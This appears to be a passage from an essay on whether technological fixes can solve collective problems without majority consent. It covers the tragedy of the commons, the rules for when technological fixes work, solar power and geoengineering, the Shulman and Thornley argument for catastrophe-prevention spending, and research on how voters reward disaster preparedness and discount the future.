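Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share it, and an extra cow is worth 100 to its owner but does damage worth 150, which all ten bear equally. The owner gains 100 − 15 = 85, so each herder does better by adding a cow, whatever the others do. But if all ten add one, each loses 50 (100 − 150 = −50). Better grass would help only for a while, because the herders would keep adding cows until the damage returned.

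Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He had in mind rules such as taxes and parking charges, which people grumble about but support because they bind everyone else as well. All ten herders would gain from a limit on cows, so it should not be hard to find a majority for one.

Like Weinberg, Hardin had given up on changing behaviour by appealing to each person's conscience. He even thought that such appeals would eventually breed conscience out of the population, since the people who responded would have fewer children. The two disagreed about which problems needed Weinberg's remedy, a device that would work whatever people wanted, and which needed Hardin's, a single decision that would bind everyone.

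| Problem | Weinberg's view | Hardin's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | The hydrogen bomb gives leaders a selfish reason to keep the peace | The nuclear arms race has no technical solution |
| Population | The IUD makes the problem much less hopeless | Society must limit the freedom to have children |
| Pollution | Cheap nuclear energy and electric cars would clean the air | Laws or taxes must make it cheaper to clean up than to pollute |

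Hardin and Weinberg both accepted that technology can solve some problems but not others. Hardin wrote of a class of problems without technical solutions, which implies that other problems have them. Weinberg counted racial segregation among the problems that need a social solution, and named the Supreme Court's ruling against it as the kind of measure that society must eventually use.

On population, events have mostly favoured Weinberg, though not in the way he expected. Many Indian women had pain and bleeding from the IUD, demand fell, and the government came to rely on sterilisation. During the state of emergency of 1975–77, it sterilised about 8 million people in a single year, many of them under pressure, and voters removed it from office in 1977. India's birth rate has since fallen to about two children per woman, largely by choice, so the coercion Hardin proposed proved unnecessary.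 Many people in rich countries now worry about having too few births. Contraceptives made these declines easier, but so did schooling, rising incomes and better child survival.

Hardin's reasoning is also weaker for long-run problems than for crowded pastures. If the damage came 40 years later and fell on people who don't yet own cows, each of today's herders would gain the full 100 from an extra cow and lose nothing, so none would have a selfish reason to vote for a limit. They would be more likely to adopt a device that they wanted for their own purposes and that happened to spare the grass.

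Rules do not always need a national majority. *Governing the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, includes examples of local communities that looked after shared resources without regulation from above. She received a Nobel Prize for this work in 2009, according to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*. Eight billion people who share an atmosphere are not well placed to do the same, because they cannot watch each other the way neighbours who share a pasture can.

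### Three rules for telling when a fix will work

Neither Weinberg nor Hardin offered much of a test for new cases. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed one in *Nature* in 2008. It addresses why people could put a man on the moon but not improve life in the ghetto, a puzzle long associated with Nelson and repeated in Yaqub (2015).

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the contrast. Researchers have studied both at length, but only vaccination has made great progress. No method of teaching reading has achieved lasting or widespread dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century. They drew three rules from this:

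1. The technology must contain most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine does, so it works even in a dysfunctional health system.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research is most likely to help decisively if it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

A method of teaching reading fails the first rule because its results depend so much on the teacher, the child and the school. A fix that meets the second rule can reduce the need for agreement. If its benefit is plain, doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can coordinate without sharing the same values. Vaccines have met moral and practical opposition from the start, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute, and later versions have resolved some of the objections.

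The rules are harder to apply in advance. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* reports that Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that climate research should focus on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Capture fits their first rule well because it removes the gas directly, while a clean power station helps only if it displaces a dirty one. But capture remained expensive. Scientific American's *Carbon-Reduction Plans Rely on Tech That Doesn’t Exist* reported that the Orca plant in Iceland, then promoted as the world's biggest, removed about 4,000 tons a year at $600 to $1,000 a ton. Microsoft emitted nearly 14 million tons in 2021, so offsetting its emissions would have taken roughly 3,500 such plants and over $8 billion a year.

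The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts total carbon removal at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, mainly from planting forests. Fossil fuels emit around 38 billion tonnes a year. Meanwhile, a low-carbon energy source became one of the clearest successes in the history of technology.

### Cheap solar power

The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, from about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour to 4.3 cents. Solar power does well on all three rules. A panel makes electricity wherever the sun shines, without any change in its owner's habits. A meter measures its output, and researchers had a standard silicon cell to improve, first demonstrated by Bell Laboratories in 1954. The main reservation about the first rule is that panels produce nothing at night, so replacing coal and gas also takes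 batteries, power lines and a well-run grid.

The price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel therefore costs

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

of its original price. But somebody has to buy the early panels while they are still a bad bargain, and for years that was mostly people whom governments had paid or obliged to do so. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to connect solar producers and buy their electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. Customers met the cost through a surcharge on their bills, which peaked at 6.88 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours paid about 240 euros that year to support renewable energy of all kinds. For a household of two, that is about half as much per person as the 250 euros that Randers thought Norwegians would never pay.

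Other governments also helped. China supported its manufacturers with cheap loans and land, and Chinese factories now make more than 80% of the world's panels. The United States introduced a 30% tax credit for buyers in 2006, and California has required panels on most new homes since 2020.

So politics had a large part in producing the world's best technical remedy for climate change, which undermines the idea that engineers could have managed without it. But the agreement this required was unusually easy to get. A few countries paid to make solar panels cheap, and people elsewhere then bought them for their own reasons. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly because its grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. The result is also harder to undo than a carbon tax, which stops working when a government repeals it. Congress voted in 2025 to end the American solar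 tax credit for homeowners, but manufacturers kept what they had learned about making panels cheaply.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Volcanoes have shown that the basic mechanism works, and Acemoglu (2021) notes that global temperatures fell by about 0.5°C in the three years after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. Interest in such technologies grew as climate treaties disappointed. Ensia's *Why geoengineering can be only part of the climate solution* (2015) sums up the reasoning as "if policy can't work, perhaps technology might".

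Spraying would also be cheap. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, around a tenth of what German electricity customers were paying each year for renewables. One rich country could probably manage it alone. Spraying is therefore a nearly perfect example of a technological fix that needs few people's consent, yet it has provoked some of the strongest demands for consent.

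Pielke, who proposed the iron law of climate policy, applied the three rules to solar geoengineering in *Why I Support a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering Technologies* (2022) and concluded that it fails all three. He argues that scientists do not fully understand what the particles would do, because the particles would affect the climate directly, indirectly and through feedbacks. The effects would also be hard to judge. If a government started spraying and Texas then had a disastrous cold spell, some people would blame the spraying, others would blame bad luck, and scientists might well produce conflicting answers. Similarly, in the last century, people blamed weather modifiers for bad weather whether or not they had caused it. There is also no working core to improve, because there is no other planet on which to practise.

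His verdict on the first rule seems too strong. The Pinatubo eruption is good evidence that particles lower the average temperature, even if their effect on rainfall in a particular country is uncertain. They would do nothing, however, about the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic. His argument from the second rule is better, because a country that suffered a drought could blame its neighbour without proof, and measurements would probably not settle the quarrel.

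Disputes over geoengineering have already started. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a balloon flight for a Harvard geoengineering project after the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them. The flight would only have tested equipment without releasing particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Mexico's government announced a ban on experiments in 2023, after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there without permission. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025, partly because some people believe that aircraft are already spraying chemicals on them.

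More than 60 researchers have proposed the international agreement that Pielke supports. Its members would refuse to fund the technology, grant patents on it, allow outdoor experiments or deploy it, and would oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions. Pielke admits that this creates a paradox, because opponents argue that scientists know too little about the effects but also oppose experiments from which scientists might learn more. In 2021, by contrast, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years.

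A programme would also need support for a long time. The particles fall out of the sky within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a later government stopped spraying after several decades of rising emissions, much of the warming that the particles had masked would arrive within a few years. Voters who doubt that their successors will maintain a carbon tax have at least as much reason to doubt that they will maintain the spraying, and ending the spraying would do more harm than ending the tax.

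### Machines as laws

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that choosing a technology is itself a political act. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, his 1980 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, compares major innovations to acts of legislation, because both set up a framework for public life that can last for generations. Society first decides whether to adopt a technology, such as a dam or a nuclear reactor, and then how to design it, which can matter just as much. Society has the most freedom to choose at the beginning, and less as people invest money and form habits around the existing design.

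One of Winner's cases is a mechanical tomato harvester developed with public money at the University of California. A lawsuit on behalf of farmworkers and others accused the university of helping a handful of private interests at the expense of workers, small farmers and consumers. Winner attributed this to decades of agricultural research that favoured large businesses, not to a deliberate plot. People who objected to the results seemed to be against progress.

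Winner also considered a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of politics. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which nobody can keep safely without a strict and secretive chain of command, even in a democracy. This is a problem for Weinberg, whose technological fix for war depends on giving a few people enormous power that voters can hardly supervise. Other technologies are less closely tied to one kind of politics. The environmentalist Denis Hayes thought scattered solar panels suited freedom and equality better than nuclear power did, but Winner points out that advocates of solar energy did not claim it required democracy. China has since built enormous solar farms, which suggests they were right to be cautious.

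Winner makes it hard to call a technical remedy non-political. But a decision can be political without needing majority support, and most of the choices he describes went ahead without a public vote. In that narrower sense, technology often does bypass the majority, which is part of what worried him.

### Donors and separate communities

Philanthropists can pay for a remedy without asking voters. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding crop research in Mexico in the 1940s that led to high-yielding wheat. More recently, donors have supported research on AI alignment, and Acemoglu reports that Bill Gates has backed work on solar geoengineering. Private money is most useful at an early stage, when a few million dollars can test an idea that no government will fund. It cannot replace public budgets. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity for all purposes in 2024, and the federal government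 spent more than eleven times as much. A donor also answers to fewer people than almost any politician, which has both advantages and drawbacks if the project affects the whole world.

The economist Robin Hanson's work on culture suggests another alternative to persuading everyone. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his view that harmful habits can now spread almost everywhere, because the world has far fewer distinct cultures than it once had and little pressure to weed out their mistakes. His main example is falling birth rates. Changing a whole culture means changing billions of minds, but a small, insular group can keep different habits without persuading outsiders, and may eventually outgrow the rest.

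In remarks quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson says that the Amish and Mennonites double in number every twenty years and could dominate in a few centuries. There were about 400,000 Amish in North America in 2024. At that rate, they would need nearly ten doublings, or about 195 years, to match the present population of the United States. Hanson expects several centuries of decline and a loss of liberty in the meantime. In *Overcoming Bias*, he therefore hopes for new ways to adapt that do not depend on mass death and fragmentation.

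Separate communities cannot protect themselves from a warming climate or a pandemic, and they need the majority around them to tolerate them. The Amish, for example, can take their children out of school at about 14 because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Wisconsin could not stop them.

### Money, permission and adoption

A technical remedy still needs public support, even if it never appears on a ballot. The first solar panels needed subsidies, even though their owners got electricity in return. Removing carbon dioxide from the air is harder to sell, because the benefit is spread across the whole world and the customer gets hardly any of it. Noema's *‘Climate Delusion’ Or Vital Solution?* describes one carbon removal company, Heirloom, which sells its services to firms such as Microsoft that want to offset their emissions. Heirloom had also won $50 million of federal money towards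 one plant, and could have received up to $600 million. Voluntary payments can fund a few plants, but removing billions of tonnes a year would almost certainly require taxes or legal obligations.

Technology often needs local permission. In 2024 *USA Today* found that about 15% of American counties had effectively blocked large new wind farms, solar farms or both. People who like solar power in general can still vote against a solar farm nearby. Developers can usually build elsewhere, so these refusals slow the technology down without stopping it. Solar geoengineering could not avoid the places that refused it, because the particles would spread around the world.

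Adoption matters more for some remedies than for others. Each solar panel cuts emissions a little, even if the neighbours don't want one. Vaccination protects a whole community only if nearly everyone takes part. One person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so to prevent outbreaks the immune share must be at least

1 − 1/15 ≈ 93%.

Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of the people who take them, so around 96% of people must take them to stop the disease from spreading. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5% of American kindergarten children had received both doses. The vaccine meets all of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, but it depends on the cooperation of a much larger share of the public than any election or constitutional amendment requires. American states have long secured much of that cooperation through laws that require children to be vaccinated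 to attend school.

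## The view that present interests justify most catastrophe prevention

Even engineering remedies cost public money, so it matters how much taxpayers themselves would benefit. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the benefit would be large enough to give even entirely selfish Americans good reason to want far more spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. If they are right, the second step of the three-step argument fails for most of the important measures, because those measures require no sacrifice for distant generations.

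Shulman and Thornley write partly for longtermists, people who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. The best-known argument for longtermism is that an enormous number of people could live in the future, and that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if they never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that a government guided by this argument would go much too far. If it counted 100 trillion future people, a measure that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives on average, which would be worth $700 billion at $7 million a life.

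Such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and train them to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call such a programme "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They agree that voters would refuse some solutions, but they think humanity can get most of the safety it needs from measures that voters have no reason to refuse.

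### From a 17% risk to a $646 billion benefit

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risks for the next 100 years from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If the risk is the same in every decade, it comes to about 1.85% per decade, since 0.9815^10 ≈ 0.83. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in one this decade is at least

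5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%.

Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures for the United States and estimate what it would cost over ten years.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Biodefence as in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, including prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
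| A national network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They put the package's cost at $400 billion to be safe. They expect it to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That means that if a thousand worlds like ours adopted the package, at least one would avoid a catastrophe as a result. They consider this a low bar that the package plausibly meets, but say they don't have space for a full defence.

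They price the lives saved using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies infer such figures mainly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

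Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure. A reduction of 0.1 points in the global risk reduces each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume, again to be cautious, that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives ten years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit today is

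$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

This is comfortably more than $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth about $517 billion even to them alone. It breaks even if it reduces the risk by

0.1 × 400/646 ≈ 0.062 percentage points,

or about 1 in 1,600. The 17% appears nowhere in this last part of the calculation. Its role is to make the reduction believable, because it is easier to remove 0.062 points from a risk of 1.85% than from a much smaller one.

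### If the risk is ten times smaller

Ord's estimates date from 2020. His 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, so the 50% now looks low. The 20% is a judgement about something that has never happened, and it could easily be too high or too low.

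The package also devotes only about 3% of its spending to AI, which accounts for more than half of the total estimated risk. If that spending achieved nothing, the other measures would have to remove about 8% of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war for the package to break even.

If the true risk is 0.185% per decade, a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, and the package removes the same share of it, the benefits also fall to a tenth. Their more favourable assumptions are a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate, and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points in the original risk, which they consider a better estimate than 0.1.

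| Assumptions | Benefit if the risk is 1.85% | Benefit if the risk is 0.185% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package removes 5% of the risk; $7 million a life; 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $65 billion |
| Package removes 27% of the risk; $7 million a life; 7% discount rate | $3,230 billion | $323 billion |
| Package removes 27% of the risk; $11.8 million a life; 3% discount rate | $8,050 billion | $805 billion |

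At $400 billion, the package passes every test in the middle column but only one in the last. On the cautious assumptions, it would have to remove a third of the smaller risk to break even. Someone who thinks Ord's figures are ten times too high can still accept the conclusion, but only if they are fairly optimistic about how much $400 billion would reduce the risk.

The pandemic measures have a second defence, which does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. The economists Cutler and Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. If the measures cut that by a fifth, they are worth

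0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year,

and they cost about $30 billion. The margin is thin. However, Cutler and Summers expected 625,000 American deaths, about half the number eventually confirmed, and the sum leaves out anything worse than COVID-19. A voter who dismisses the danger from AI could still accept over 90% of the spending on these grounds.

### Refuges and what people will give

Some measures would do a lot for the distant future but very little for anyone alive now. The main example is refuges, which are well-equipped shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. They would save only a small portion of the present population, so there is little reason to build them if we count only present lives.

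Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as people are willing to pay for them out of concern for others. They call this altruistic willingness to pay, and follow the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein in arguing that agencies should count it. There is some precedent. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend

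$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year,

which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive ones.

They hope that longtermists can persuade people to give more. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly caused it. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. But agreeing that extinction is uniquely bad costs nothing, so these answers don't show that people would pay $5 a year to prevent it.

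Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. One reason is that the best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, also save present lives cheaply enough to pass the test. The other is that each extra measure achieves less than the last. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting over a thousand people, and that such an outbreak has a 10% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and monitoring would halve the second. Whichever comes first removes 0.5 percentage points, and the other then removes only 0.25. This reasoning is sound for measures that overlap, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain under either policy, so "almost as much" is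 their judgement.

Their most demanding request is that longtermists keep to this limit permanently. Once the government has funded everything that passes the test, longtermists should not press it for more, even in private. A credible promise to stop there would keep other citizens from suspecting that longtermists would use power to impose heavy burdens on them. Citizens who suspect this may shut longtermists out of politics altogether, which would leave both present and future people worse off.

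### Ord's objections

Ord, whose risk estimates the calculation uses, raised several objections in an online discussion of a draft. He denied that longtermism leads to extreme demands. Someone can think that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may force the present generation to give up, just as someone can value foreigners equally without wanting to give them everything. Other people care about extinction because they do not want to be the generation that breaks a chain stretching back thousands of generations. Ord proposed only that the world raise its spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

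Thornley agreed that these versions of longtermism make no extreme demands, but answered that a government cannot use them to decide when to stop. An official needs to know how much a measure must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs, which cost-benefit analysis can establish. Ord also observed that $400 billion was about 2% of a year's American output, which seemed close to his own figure. Thornley pointed out that the package would spend that sum over ten years, so it comes to about 0.2% a year. This is more than Ord's first step would require and about a fifth of his long-term target.

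Ord's other main objection was to the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He thought it conflated two claims, that a policy could not survive in a democracy and that it would be wrong to try to enact it. Voters elect representatives partly for their judgement, and people admire leaders who saw before the public did that slavery had to end. He suggested the term "democratically infeasible" if the problem is only that the policy would fail.

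Thornley replied that there is nothing wrong with advocating a policy that most people currently reject, if the aim is to change their minds. He thought it both wrong and infeasible for a government to impose costs far beyond what the present generation is willing to pay. Ord accepted this for extreme cases, such as halving everyone's income to reduce the risk by one in a million. But he doubted that every inefficient policy is undemocratic, and gave the example of a safety rule that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life. Thornley agreed, and said the objection applies only when the cost exceeds what people would pay by both a large factor and a large amount.

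That leaves many cases where a government might act slightly ahead of public opinion without betraying anyone. The distinction between advocating and imposing does not quite settle who may act in these cases. Shulman and Thornley welcome campaigns to change what citizens want but ask longtermists not to lobby the government for policies citizens do not yet support, while Ord's example of slavery suggests that leaders sometimes have to act before public opinion changes.

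### Do voters reward prevention?

A policy can pass cost-benefit analysis without winning a majority, as the earlier example of five voters showed. Spread evenly, $400 billion comes to about $120 a year for each American, or $10 a month. In the poll that Pielke cites, Americans were about equally divided over paying that much to combat climate change. They might value their own survival more highly. But the value of a statistical life is estimated mostly from workers' choices about dangers they know, such as falling off a roof, and most voters have never thought about their chance of dying from an engineered virus. Shulman and Thornley themselves say that calls for such measures are unlikely to win much public support while people don't know about the risks.

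*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses US election results to test how voters respond to federal disaster spending. It combines county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending, to see whether the president's party did better in a county after the government spent more there. The method compares each county with itself over time and allows for national swings. Healy and Malhotra counted spending in the three years before each election, and separated disaster relief from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

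Relief won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the share of the president's party by

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points,

which works out at about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness won none. The estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it was precise enough to rule out a reward anywhere near as large as the one for relief.

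Yet preparedness was an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented an average of about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The next dollar might do less if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

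This is a problem for the expectation that governments will adopt whatever passes cost-benefit analysis, but it does not show that voters object to prevention. Voters did not significantly punish presidents for it either, and a policy can survive if voters merely tolerate it. The evidence also comes from very small budgets. Preparedness cost less than $1 per person a year, and voters who overlooked that amount might well notice spending of $120 per person a year.

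Several later studies also found that relief wins votes. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, describes a Brazilian study in which voters rewarded the president's party for both relief and preparedness spending after droughts, although the reward for relief was larger and more consistent. Hartmann also ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants chose between imaginary candidates for parliament whose policies varied at random. They gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but when they learned that a policy had worked, they valued the two about equally.

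Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the main challenge in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, arguing that Healy and Malhotra measured electoral rewards rather than what voters want. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief and 20% would prioritize relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023 found a similar preference, although support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the drop in support for spending more on relief.

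Gilens and colleagues also described imaginary governors, some of whom had increased disaster spending by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

People may be more generous in surveys than in voting booths, so the researchers looked for real votes and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were ordinary referendums that a legislature put to voters at a general election, and 82% of those passed, compared with 75% of all such referendums. With only 11 cases, that difference means little, but voters were clearly not hostile to these measures. The largest measures provided billions of dollars. California's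 Proposition 1E, for example, provided $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006 and passed with 64% of the vote.

The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what each governor had done. In a real election, voters have to find out for themselves, and the news rarely covers a new levee unless it fails. Healy and Malhotra found that the only relief that won votes was money paid directly to individuals, which is easy to notice. They also mention Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this gain, but it suggests that voters may reward prevention when they see it.

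Politicians seem to misread the public too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise spending on prevention, and voters cannot reward spending they don't know about.

Public attention also fades after a disaster. Proposition 1E passed the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and its supporters mentioned the hurricane on the ballot. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levee and pump repair as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The difference in questions accounts for some of the fall but probably not all of it.

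### Pandemic funding after COVID-19

After COVID-19 killed more than 1.2 million Americans, ignorance of the danger could no longer explain a lack of preparation. Congress provided huge sums during the emergency but increased permanent budgets much less. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), core funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has been roughly flat since, before adjusting for inflation. Shulman and Thornley note that an early version of President Biden's main spending bill included $2.7 billion to prevent pandemics, but Congress removed the money before passing the bill as the Inflation Reduction Act.

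In March 2024, Axios (2024) reported that most of the country had moved on from COVID-19. A spending package that month gave $65 million more to the federal agency that develops emergency vaccines and treatments, and $15 million more to the national stockpile. It also took back $4.3 billion in COVID-19 funding.

The main federal law on preparedness, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, has been overdue for renewal since 2023. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, explains that Congress has kept many of the Act's programmes going through temporary spending bills. A large package in December 2024 included a renewal, but Congress dropped it after members of President-elect Trump's transition team complained about the package's size and scope. Abramsky (2026), in *Experts Sound the Alarm*, reports an estimate that state and local governments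 have lost $11.4 billion in funding for pandemic response since the start of 2025.

Officials in the same government think it spends far too little. In July 2026, federal health agencies estimated that they would need $53.5 billion over the next three years to prepare for pandemics and other health emergencies, as CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports. If funding stays flat, they will get $20 billion. The White House, meanwhile, asked Congress to cut the lead agency's budget by $355 million in 2027, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

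Wastewater monitoring, the second most expensive item in Shulman and Thornley's package, shows that a good ratio of benefits to costs does not by itself secure funding. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* cites a RAND Corporation estimate that the existing American system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year, the expected net benefit is about $15 per person a year, or $5 billion for the whole country. The system's funding is running out, although senators from both parties have introduced a bill to strengthen it.

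It is hard to blame a hostile majority for any of this. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, most people, including most Trump voters and most people who distrust the government, said that the government should have spent more to prepare before COVID-19 arrived. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, notes that Congress rejected the administration's plan for deep cuts to the health agencies in 2025 and looked set to do so again. Legislators will defend an existing budget, but they have seen little to gain from enlarging it, and a vote for preparedness has to compete with everything else Congress must pass before a deadline.

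## Do voters undervalue the future or doubt the promise?

A voter who rejects a long-run policy may care little about the future, or may care about it but doubt that the government will deliver. If most voters care little about the future, the second step of the three-step argument is fairly secure, since nobody knows how to make a whole electorate more patient. If they doubt the government, it could win some of them over by changing who runs the policy or what happens to the money.

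A refusal looks the same in both cases. An impatient voter might turn down the earlier policy that cost 100 and returned 300 after 40 years. Someone who doesn't discount at all, but who thinks that each year brings a 2.7% chance of the government abandoning the policy, expects to get back

300 × 0.973^40 ≈ 100,

and is on the point of refusing too. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* that the standard ways of measuring patience have the same defect, because they mix up people's attitudes to time and to risk. An experiment can do better if it changes the delay and the promise separately.

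### Moving the benefit further away

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran such an experiment in 2008. They gave American adults a short briefing about the financial problems of Social Security, the public pension programme. If nobody acted, taxes would eventually rise and benefits fall, each by $300 a year. The government could avoid this by making smaller changes immediately and saving the money. Some participants read that the trouble would arrive in 5 years, others in 10 or 40.

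*Does Timing Matter?* (2008), a working paper on the first 1,067 participants, reports that a majority opposed the reform. Average support was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was 0.10 higher when the benefits were 5 years away rather than 40. Having a college degree made about as much difference. So people did discount the future, but not drastically.

They also didn't discount it as the 40-year calculation assumes. In some versions of the briefing, the benefit was the same at every date, so the return on the money fell from about 15% a year to about 2% as the delay grew. In others, the benefit grew with the delay, which kept the return at 2.9%. Which version people read made no detectable difference. They disliked waiting, but they didn't require a larger benefit for a longer wait.

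To test for doubt, Jacobs and Matthews told some participants that experts agreed the plan would work. This barely changed participants' confidence in the plan, and in the first wave of interviews it did not clearly change the effect of delay. Answers about trust were more informative. Among participants who got no reassurance and thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay fell by 18 points out of 100 as the benefits moved from 5 to 40 years away. The delay had no detectable effect among those who got no reassurance but thought the government wasted less.

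After a second wave of interviews, Jacobs and Matthews concluded in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) that uncertainty explained much of the bias towards the present, and they found little evidence of impatience. Respondents were unsure whether politicians would keep their commitments, and whether the policy would work even if they did. By this stage the reassurance did seem to help, and *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), their summary for general readers, reports that it significantly reduced the effect of delay.

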